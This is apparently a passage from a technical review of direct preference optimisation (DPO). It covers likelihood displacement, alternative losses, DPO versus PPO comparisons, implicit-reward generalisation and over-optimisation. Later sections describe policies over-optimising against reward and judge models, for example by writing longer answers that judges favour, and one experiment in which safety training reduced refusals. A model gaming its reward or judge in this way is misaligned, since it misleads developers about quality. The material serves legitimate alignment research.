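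Training with FestDPO on Pick-a-Pic v2 improved human ratings of images from SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. Across 80 prompts, the average rating for match to the prompt rose from 3.68 to 4.20, and the average for aesthetics rose from 3.15 to 3.86. The best competing method, PSO, reached 3.77 and 3.29. PSO normally compares training images with fresh samples from the policy, but in this experiment it used only the fixed dataset, which may have weakened it. Using 8 or 24 samples instead of 12 hardly changed FestDPO's PickScore.

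FestDPO also worked on a one-step generator of protein backbones, where the encoder made the comparison independent of how a structure is rotated. Training on 8,000 pairs ranked by how much of each structure was in β-sheets, a common folding pattern, raised that share from 15% to 30% in the generated proteins. The generated structures also became slightly more alike.

*D2PO* (Kim, Choi and Han, 2026) uses DPO to tune a diffusion model's noise levels and guidance weights for generation in a few steps, leaving the network frozen. This setting also lacks a usable probability, so Kim, Choi and Han substitute one that falls as an image gets further from the sampler's output, with distance measured by the frozen network's noise predictions. The preferred image in each pair comes from the same sampler running with more steps, so no person or reward model has to rank the outputs.

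## Why the preferred response can become less probable, from 2024

When DPO trained the speech model DiTAR to vary its pitch, the preferred clips became less probable by one measure, as did the dispreferred ones. Preferred responses often become less probable in language models too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the preferred samples falls during training even though the loss is also falling. Researchers have proposed several causes and changed the loss in several ways to prevent it, but they disagree about how often it does harm.

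### Two policies with the same loss

The three-output example from Azar and colleagues showed that the DPO loss can fall while both outputs in a pair become less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives both outputs a probability of 0.10. One trained policy gives the preferred output 0.20 and the dispreferred one 0.05, and another gives them 0.04 and 0.01. The gap in log-ratios is log 4 in both cases, so at β = 1 the DPO loss is 0.223 for both policies. Yet the second policy has moved most of the pair's probability to outputs that nobody compared.

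*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that lowering the dispreferred sample's probability can be enough to drive the loss to zero. As that probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the gap between the two samples' log-probabilities grows however unlikely the preferred sample is.

The loss therefore permits displacement, but this does not explain why training would cause it. If the policy were a table with a separate adjustable score for every output, a DPO step would raise the preferred output's score, lower the dispreferred output's score by the same amount and leave the other scores unchanged. The preferred output would then always become more probable. In a neural network, outputs share parameters, so lowering the probability of the dispreferred output can also lower that of others, including the preferred one.

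Some decline is also a matter of arithmetic. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument by DPO's developers about the average log-ratio over the reference policy's own outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

Moving the policy away from the reference policy lowers the average log-probability of outputs sampled from the reference policy. In the three-output example used to derive the loss, even the optimal policy lowers this average by 0.327. If a developer has first fine-tuned the reference policy on the preferred samples, those samples resemble its usual outputs, so their average log-probability should fall too. The fall is not inevitable, because Razin and colleagues found sets of pairs on which the preferred samples gained probability. According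 to *MaPPO*, DPO's developers had concluded that it was inevitable.

### Similar outputs share parameters

Pal and colleagues, who developed a variant called DPO-Positive, traced displacement to pairs that differ in only a few words. Others attributed it to limited model capacity, large training sets or the initial SFT phase. Razin and colleagues tested a case too simple for most of these explanations to apply. They trained three models with DPO, using a single prompt per run. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with in one token. The next table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

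| Model | Preferred token | Dispreferred token | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none of note |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as the lower-case form, so the model's answer did not change. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse outputs. In one example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it answer "Yes". Similar results appeared in models without an SFT phase and with the IPO loss instead of DPO's.

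Their explanation starts from the last step of a language model. The network turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and every token in the vocabulary also has a vector. A token's score is the dot product of the two, and the scores determine the probabilities. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This subtraction removes what the two words have in common, so the remaining direction may have little to do with "No".

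For example, let the vectors be (1, 1) for "No", (1, 2) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, −1). Moving the hidden embedding one unit in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, but raises the score of "Yes" by 1. If the embedding starts at (2, −0.5), the probabilities are 0.60 for "No", 0.37 for "Never" and 0.03 for "Yes". After it moves two units, they are 0.26, 0.02 and 0.72. "No" has become more probable relative to "Never", which reduces the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes". Real training also changes the token vectors, which can offset part of this effect.

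For longer outputs, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Razin and colleagues summarised their effect in the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and dispreferred samples. The score is high when the two sums point the same way and $H_l$ is large. To test the CHES score, the group used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred samples' log-probability fell further in sets with higher scores and rose in the set with the lowest. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict the falls. Two answers can therefore differ in most of their words and still have embeddings similar enough for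 training to make the preferred answer less probable.

### Training to refuse made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then looked for harm in a realistic task, training models to refuse unsafe requests. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the prompts in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose the preferred answer when both were of the same type.

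After DPO, the share of training prompts that Gemma refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals of held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the change, because nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", when DPO made one refusal less probable, the other became less probable too, and compliant answers became more probable.

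Adding an SFT term on the preferred samples prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rates by more. Those pairs mostly contained one refusal and one compliant answer, so discarding pairs in which both answers refuse or both comply might achieve much of the gain. Training on SORRY-Bench's own human-labelled answers, which came from a range of models, caused no displacement.

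### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied where the lost probability goes. They showed that when gradient descent lowers one token's probability, it raises the score of every other token by an amount proportional to its current probability, so the most probable token gains most. They call this the squeezing effect.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 pushes the third one down. The scores of the first two rise by 0.90 and 0.09, and the third falls by 0.99. The new probabilities are 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002, so the second token has lost about half its probability even though the loss did not target it. If the probabilities had started at 0.60, 0.09 and 0.31, the same step would have reduced the second token only to 0.073. Pushing down a token that is already unlikely therefore takes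 more probability from the alternatives to the most likely token.

DPO also pushes up the preferred token's probability, and when the preferred and dispreferred tokens follow the same text, the two pushes cancel the squeezing. But once the two outputs diverge, the pushes act on different contexts, and the squeezing in the dispreferred output's context can spread to similar contexts, including those in the preferred output.

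Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, training each on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data or UltraFeedback. During training, they tracked the probability of several kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases of both samples and answers to other questions. All of them became less probable. To find where the probability had gone, they tracked the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred sample. The log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, faster than that of the preferred samples had risen during SFT. This concentration of probability makes a model more likely to repeat its most common phrases. Training usually involves far fewer passes over the data, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary training.

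As a remedy, the theory suggests making the dispreferred responses more likely before DPO makes them less likely. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both responses in each pair and comparing the result with ordinary SFT. Before DPO, the model trained on both responses won 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge.

The squeezing effect is also a reason to prefer on-policy data, since a policy rarely assigns very low probability to its own outputs. But displacement still occurred in the refusal experiment, where the models had generated their own pairs. On-policy sampling therefore avoids this cause of displacement but not the other, which is similarity between the two outputs in a pair.

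### Changing the loss

The simplest remedies penalise a low probability for the preferred sample. Writing $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the two samples, an added SFT term with weight α gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+SFT}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

DPO-Positive acts only when the preferred sample falls below its reference probability, and subtracts the shortfall from the gap:

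$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\left(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

Other methods score the two samples separately. D’Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, proposed two such losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

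APO-zero pushes the preferred sample up and the dispreferred one down. APO-down lowers both, and the dispreferred one further.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derived noise contrastive alignment (NCA) from the task of deciding whether a single output came from the optimal policy or the reference policy. For a preference pair, the loss is

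$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

The first term raises the preferred sample's implicit reward and the second lowers it. They balance when that reward is log 2, so at β = 1 they push the preferred sample's probability towards twice its value under the reference model. The third term lowers the dispreferred sample's probability. NCA outperformed DPO on mathematics and coding tasks.

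Finally, normalised DPO (N-DPO), from Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, keeps the pair's total probability near its starting value. It uses length-normalised probabilities, $\bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, throughout and adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

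The next table shows each loss for the two policies from the start of the section, with β, α and λ set to 1 and each output treated as a single token.

| Loss | Before training (0.10, 0.10) | First policy (0.20, 0.05) | Second policy (0.04, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| DPO with SFT term | 2.996 | 1.833 | 3.442 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.486 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.333 | −0.195 |
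| APO-down | 0 | −0.133 | −0.514 |
| NCA | 1.386 | 1.158 | 1.469 |
| N-DPO | 0.693 | 0.273 | 2.145 |

Every loss except DPO and APO-down is lower for the first policy than for the second. The second policy still has a lower DPO-Positive and APO-zero loss than the model had before training, although for DPO-Positive this is no longer true when λ exceeds about 1.5. These two losses therefore discourage displacement but don't rule it out.

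Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) instead changes how much each pair counts. In its basic form, it multiplies a pair's DPO loss by the length-normalised probabilities of both samples under the current policy, treating the weight as a constant when computing gradients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\,\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\,\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

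If the typical token has a probability of 0.5 in both samples, the weight is 0.25. If that probability drops to 0.05 in the dispreferred sample only, the weight drops to 0.025. WPO therefore weakens the pushes that cause the most squeezing, which are those on unlikely outputs. But within each pair, its loss still depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards, so the preferred sample can still lose probability.

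### When the preferred sample should lose probability

As with SDXL and the Pick-a-Pic images, even the preferred output in a pair may be worse than what the model already produces. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs of answers that deserve 8 and 6. Making the preferred answers more likely would make this model worse. They estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback.

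When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such pairs, its best score on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers, rose by 2.7 points with APO-down, 1.1 with DPO and 0.8 with APO-zero. SFT on the preferred answers lowered it by about 2 points. The order fits their argument, but on a later version of the test the scores from the three preference losses were within half a point of one another.

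Their largest gain, 7.65 points, came from combining an APO loss with pairs in which the model wrote the dispreferred answer and GPT-4-turbo minimally revised it to make the preferred one. The two answers shared 43% of their tokens, compared with 18% in the UltraFeedback pairs. This seems to contradict the advice of Razin and colleagues to train on clearly distinct pairs. But the two results may be compatible, because shared wording doesn't reliably indicate the kind of similarity that causes displacement, and an anchored loss can counter the fall in the preferred answer's probability that DPO would allow.

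Im and colleagues compared several remedies on UltraFeedback. The win rates below are corrected for length and come from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with GPT-4's. The other columns give the average change in score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Win rate: Mistral-7B | Win rate: Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate: OLMo-7B | Test change: Mistral-7B | Test change: Llama-3.1-8B | Test change: OLMo-7B |
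|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% | | | |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% | −2.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% | +3.9 | +0.5 | −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% | −1.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |

DPO improved the answers of all three models, even though it made the preferred samples less probable. The SFT term and DPO-Positive, which are meant to keep those samples probable, always gave lower win rates than DPO, and sometimes lower than the original model. N-DPO did best on win rate and also avoided most of DPO's losses on the other tests. Keeping the preferred samples probable for its own sake can therefore do more harm than displacement, at least when those samples are of modest quality.

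### Telling harmless cases from harmful ones

Im and colleagues explain DPO's success by looking at individual tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities by less than 2.5, but the token that fell furthest in each answer typically fell by about 10. Suppose one token in a 200-token answer falls by 10 and the other 199 each rise by 0.02. The whole answer becomes about 400 times less probable, although nearly every token in it is more likely. If the model already seldom used the token that fell, its outputs will hardly change.

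However, the change can be harmful even if it affects few tokens. A few words at the start of an answer can decide whether a model refuses a request, and in the "No" and "Never" experiment a single token was the entire answer. A large fall in the probability of such a token matters far more than the same fall for a rare synonym. It is therefore more useful to check which tokens became less probable, how probable they were before training and what replaced them than to count them.

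The average log-probability of the preferred samples does not show which other outputs have become more probable. In the speech experiments in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that word errors sometimes fell as the preferred speech became less probable, and sometimes rose as it became more probable. A developer can learn more by sampling from the model before and after training and judging the outputs that have become common. This was easy for Razin and colleagues because a judge model can recognise a refusal. They left open how to classify displacement in open-ended answers, where the probability may spread over many outputs of uncertain quality.

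## DPO against reward-model RLHF in language models, 2024 to 2026

DPO needs no separate reward model, but methods that use one have mostly done better in comparisons published since 2024. Well-tuned PPO beats DPO by about a point on general benchmarks when both are trained on the same labels, and by far more on competitive programming. Part of PPO's advantage comes from training on samples the model generates during training. DPO can use such samples too, if a reward model, a judge or an automatic test labels them.

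### PPO and DPO on the same data

Xu and colleagues, whose tuned PPO beat DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, also compared the methods on APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. The group used an iterative version of DPO, in which the model wrote five programs for each problem and then trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, as judged by the tests. If all five programs failed, a correct solution from the dataset became the preferred sample.

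The next table gives the share of problems that CodeLlama-34B solved with at least one of five programs. Each PPO row adds one change to the row above it.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| with normalised advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| with a larger batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
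| with a slowly updated reference policy | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Before tuning, PPO did worse than iterative DPO at every level. Model size mattered too, as neither PPO nor iterative DPO improved on SFT with the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama.

On CodeContests, a harder set, the 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. It solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO. The ordinary DPO run trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which the model had not written itself, and the trained model often produced meaningless code. The zero score shows that this run collapsed, so it is weak evidence of how DPO performs when training goes well. The programming experiments also used exact test results as PPO's reward, so they do not show how PPO would perform with a learned reward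 model.

A safety experiment on Llama-2-7B did use a learned reward model, and it shows how much DPO depends on its data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO raised the share of safe answers from 41.6% to 55.4%, while PPO raised it to 99.5%. Fine-tuning first on safe answers from the preference dataset raised DPO's share to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but this last step also lowered the helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86. Iterative DPO, with a reward model labelling the new answers, reached 99.9% safe answers by its third round, but its helpfulness stayed near −3. PPO from the same starting model scored 99.6% on safety and 4.47 on helpfulness.

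*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found a much smaller gap across a broader set of skills. It started from Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, and averaged results on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. For each dataset, DPO trained directly on the preference pairs, and PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. The starting model's average score was 56.8.

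| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. Its largest gains over DPO were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Models trained with PPO also wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems far more often, which may explain some of the gain.

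The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Models trained with DPO on 14 different datasets had average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes gave the lowest average and reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. UltraFeedback, in which a language model rated separate aspects of each answer, gave the best results.

A better reward model helped PPO less than expected. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters nearly doubled the gain from picking the best of 16 answers, from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but raised the PPO-trained policy's average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better results on the mathematics test GSM8K. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average score was 64.1 for DPO, 64.9 for PPO with a reward model of the same size, and 65.8 for PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model.

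PPO can use unlabelled prompts, which helped on a specific test but not overall. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62% when PPO used GSM8K's training questions as prompts and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture did not raise the overall average, and in the Llama 3 experiment it cut the average to 58.9. A developer who chooses DPO for a general assistant therefore loses a point or two but avoids most of PPO's engineering.

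### The same loss on old and fresh samples

DPO and PPO differ in their loss, their data and their use of a reward model, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues kept the loss fixed and changed only the source of the answers. They used IPO's squared loss and expected DPO to behave similarly. The offline version trained on a fixed set of answer pairs, while the online version trained on pairs that the current policy had just generated, labelled by a preference model trained on the same fixed set.

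An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model replaced human judges, and the policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters. On all four datasets, the online version reached a higher peak win rate than the offline version and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The gap was largest on summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning cannot explain the gap, because the group tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version.

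Their next experiments tested possible explanations:

- **Coverage.** The group saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them in random order. This policy saw the same answers and labels, but on most datasets it did little better than the ordinary offline version. Chatbot Arena was an exception.
- **Answer quality.** Pairs sampled from the final online policy, which wrote much better answers than the SFT model, gave poor results. At least one answer in each pair had to come from the SFT model for offline training to work well.
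- **Loss function.** The group replaced IPO with SFT on the better of two answers. A gap remained on most datasets, but shuffled online data now did about as well as online training.
- **Model size.** Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

The shuffling result suggests that a pair is most useful when its answers are ones the policy currently tends to write. In a shuffled dataset, many pairs come too early or too late in training. Light shuffling did no harm, so the timing need not be exact, and it may be enough to collect new samples in rounds instead of at every step. The models were small by current standards, and the golden model both supplied the original labels and judged the outputs.

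Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ran a similar test with DPO itself, using Pythia models and the Reddit summarisation data. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that a reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same human labels. With the same loss and settings, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, whether training used all the human labels or only a fraction.

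Sampling cannot add information about human preferences here, because every new label comes from a reward model trained on the old ones. The group proved that both routes would end at the same policy if policies and reward models could express the same rewards and training were exact. More computation did not explain the gap either, since offline and online DPO took the same number of gradient steps, and nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely improved its results. Fresh samples therefore seem to help because the reward model has learned something better than the policy has, and its labels pass that on.

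### How well the implicit reward generalises

A separate reward model may rank unfamiliar answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on chat and feedback datasets, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, they were about equally accurate. On pairs from other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons between the two. DPO's implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average, and 7 points at worst.

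Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the difference to how each reward depends on the words in an answer. A separate reward model turns the prompt and the whole answer into one hidden embedding $h$ and multiplies it by a learned vector. If only that vector changes, a training step on one pair changes the reward of any other answer $y$ by

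$$\Delta r(x, y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{x,y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and $g$ is the same sigmoid weight as in DPO's gradient. The reward of $y$ rises if its embedding is closer to the preferred answer's than to the dispreferred one's. Embeddings reflect meaning, so an answer can benefit without sharing a single word with the training data.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of specific tokens. Suppose the training data marks "Yes" as a better one-token answer than "No", and only the token vectors can change. Each training step moves the vector for "Yes" towards the prompt's embedding and the vector for "No" away from it. The vectors for "Sure" and "Never" do not change, so the model does not learn which of them is better. Razin and colleagues proved that in this setting the implicit reward ranks unseen tokens no better than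 chance, however long training lasts.

The implicit reward can do worse than chance on longer answers. The group trained both kinds of reward on statements paired with preferred answers that agreed and dispreferred answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the separate reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Training had pushed the implicit rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction, much as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it answer "Yes".

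The weakness appears only with some kinds of unfamiliar data. After training on UltraFeedback, the separate reward model usually ranked paraphrased and translated answers better than the implicit reward did, but the implicit reward did as well or better on mathematics and code. New wording is therefore a greater concern than new subjects when reusing a DPO model as a scorer.

It is less certain that poor ranking makes a DPO-trained model worse at generating answers. Tang and colleagues found that the preference model ranked answers more accurately than policies of the same size, but among the policies, more accurate ranking was not associated with better answers. The online policies ranked the original pairs no better than chance, yet wrote better answers than the offline policies. Ranking accuracy seems a poor guide to the quality of a policy's output, though it clearly matters in a model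 that labels samples for another to learn from.

### Is an answer easier to check than to write?

Swamy and colleagues proposed that a reward model learns faster because judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A simple rule may be enough to recognise a good summary, and a reward model can learn that rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning or online DPO then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. Offline DPO searches all policies directly, including many that fit the labels but do not correspond to any simple rule.

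If this is right, the advantage should vanish when checking is no easier than writing. The group tested two such cases. In one, the model wrote summaries of only two words, and an extra round of online DPO added about one percentage point to the win rate. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary follows the wording of a human-written one, and online DPO brought no improvement. To score a summary this way, a model would need the reference text, which it could then simply write out. For ordinary summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging them is fairly simple.

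Razin and colleagues showed that DPO can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts a common version of this account, in which the implicit reward is inaccurate because DPO has to learn both. An implicit reward measures the change from the reference policy, so the correct answers can all gain on the incorrect ones and still be very rare. For a reward margin of 1 at β = 0.1, their probability needs to rise by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy would still need tens of millions of attempts to find one.

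The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. Pythia-1B's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of held-out pairs correctly, against 98.0% for a separate reward model, yet Pythia-1B could not produce any correct routes.

This result rules out one explanation for the implicit reward's lower accuracy, but not the idea that a reward model makes it easier to find a good policy. The ROUGE-L result also fits both accounts. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a reward that depends heavily on exact words should lose little from that dependence. An experiment that varied the difficulty of writing while keeping the role of wording fixed would help separate the two accounts.

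### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no reward model to exploit, but its outputs can still get worse as training continues. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model, for offline and online training alike. For RLHF, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had described this pattern with a formula for the true reward after reinforcement learning:

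$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.4, for example, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and falls back to its starting value at about 148.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three methods over-optimised, and the trends were consistent across KL budgets. Since DPO's loss does not constrain the policy outside the training dataset, the loss can keep falling while the answers get worse.

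Results also depend on the benchmark. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, longer PPO training kept improving scores from AlpacaEval's judge model but lowered scores on GSM8K and on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions. A developer who tracked only the judge's scores would therefore have trained for too long.

Answer length is one of the easiest features to over-optimise. People and judge models often prefer the longer of two answers, and DPO can satisfy many such labels by making the model slower to stop. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO-trained models wrote much longer answers than those in their training data. They subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward that the policy maximises. Repeating DPO's derivation with this penalty gives

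$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

If α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the added term is 0.5, which lowers the pair's initial weight in the gradient from 0.50 to 0.38. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter. SimPO's division by length, by contrast, does not directly penalise extra tokens.

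Length also distorts evaluation, because a judge that favours long answers will overrate a model that has learned to write them. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for this statistically.

### Who labels the new samples

Online DPO generates and labels preference pairs throughout training. Iterative DPO does so in rounds, usually with the latest policy as the new reference. Both keep DPO's loss and avoid PPO's value model, but unlike the original method, they require the policy to generate text and some way to judge it.

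Having people label each round is slow and expensive, so most of the experiments above used a reward model. DPO's own implicit reward is the cheapest alternative. Lin and colleagues compared labels from a reward model with labels from the implicit reward over two rounds of iterative DPO with Gemma-2B. The figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Labeller | Before DPO | After offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
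|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The implicit reward improved the model only about a quarter as much as the separate reward model did. With either labeller, most of the gain came in the first round. The experiment covered one small model, though the result agrees with the ranking experiments.

On dialogue, iterative DPO came much closer to PPO's performance than ordinary DPO did. Xu and colleagues scored Llama-2-7B's answers with a reward model not used in training. Ordinary DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. When GPT-4 compared PPO with iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of the time, lost 28% and tied the rest. Once developers train a reward model to provide preference labels, DPO's remaining advantages are a simpler update and one fewer network to train.

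### DPO in released models

Besides Zephyr, developers had trained Tülu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct with DPO by June 2024, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Larger projects soon combined DPO with other training stages.

Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with SFT followed by DPO. A reward model chose the best of several sampled answers for the SFT stage. The DPO stage mainly used the newest human comparisons, which included answers from the best models of earlier rounds, so the data stayed close to what the current policy would write. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. To stop the preferred answers from losing probability, Meta added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss. Meta's choice shows that DPO could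 be the better practical option at the largest scale, though Meta combined it with regular new data and a reward model.

In March 2025, Swamy and colleagues observed that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used online learning. They added that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also used on-policy reinforcement learning. Many reasoning tasks have answers that a program can check, so reinforcement learning on them needs no learned reward model. For such tasks, DPO therefore loses one of its main attractions, that it avoids training a separate reward model.

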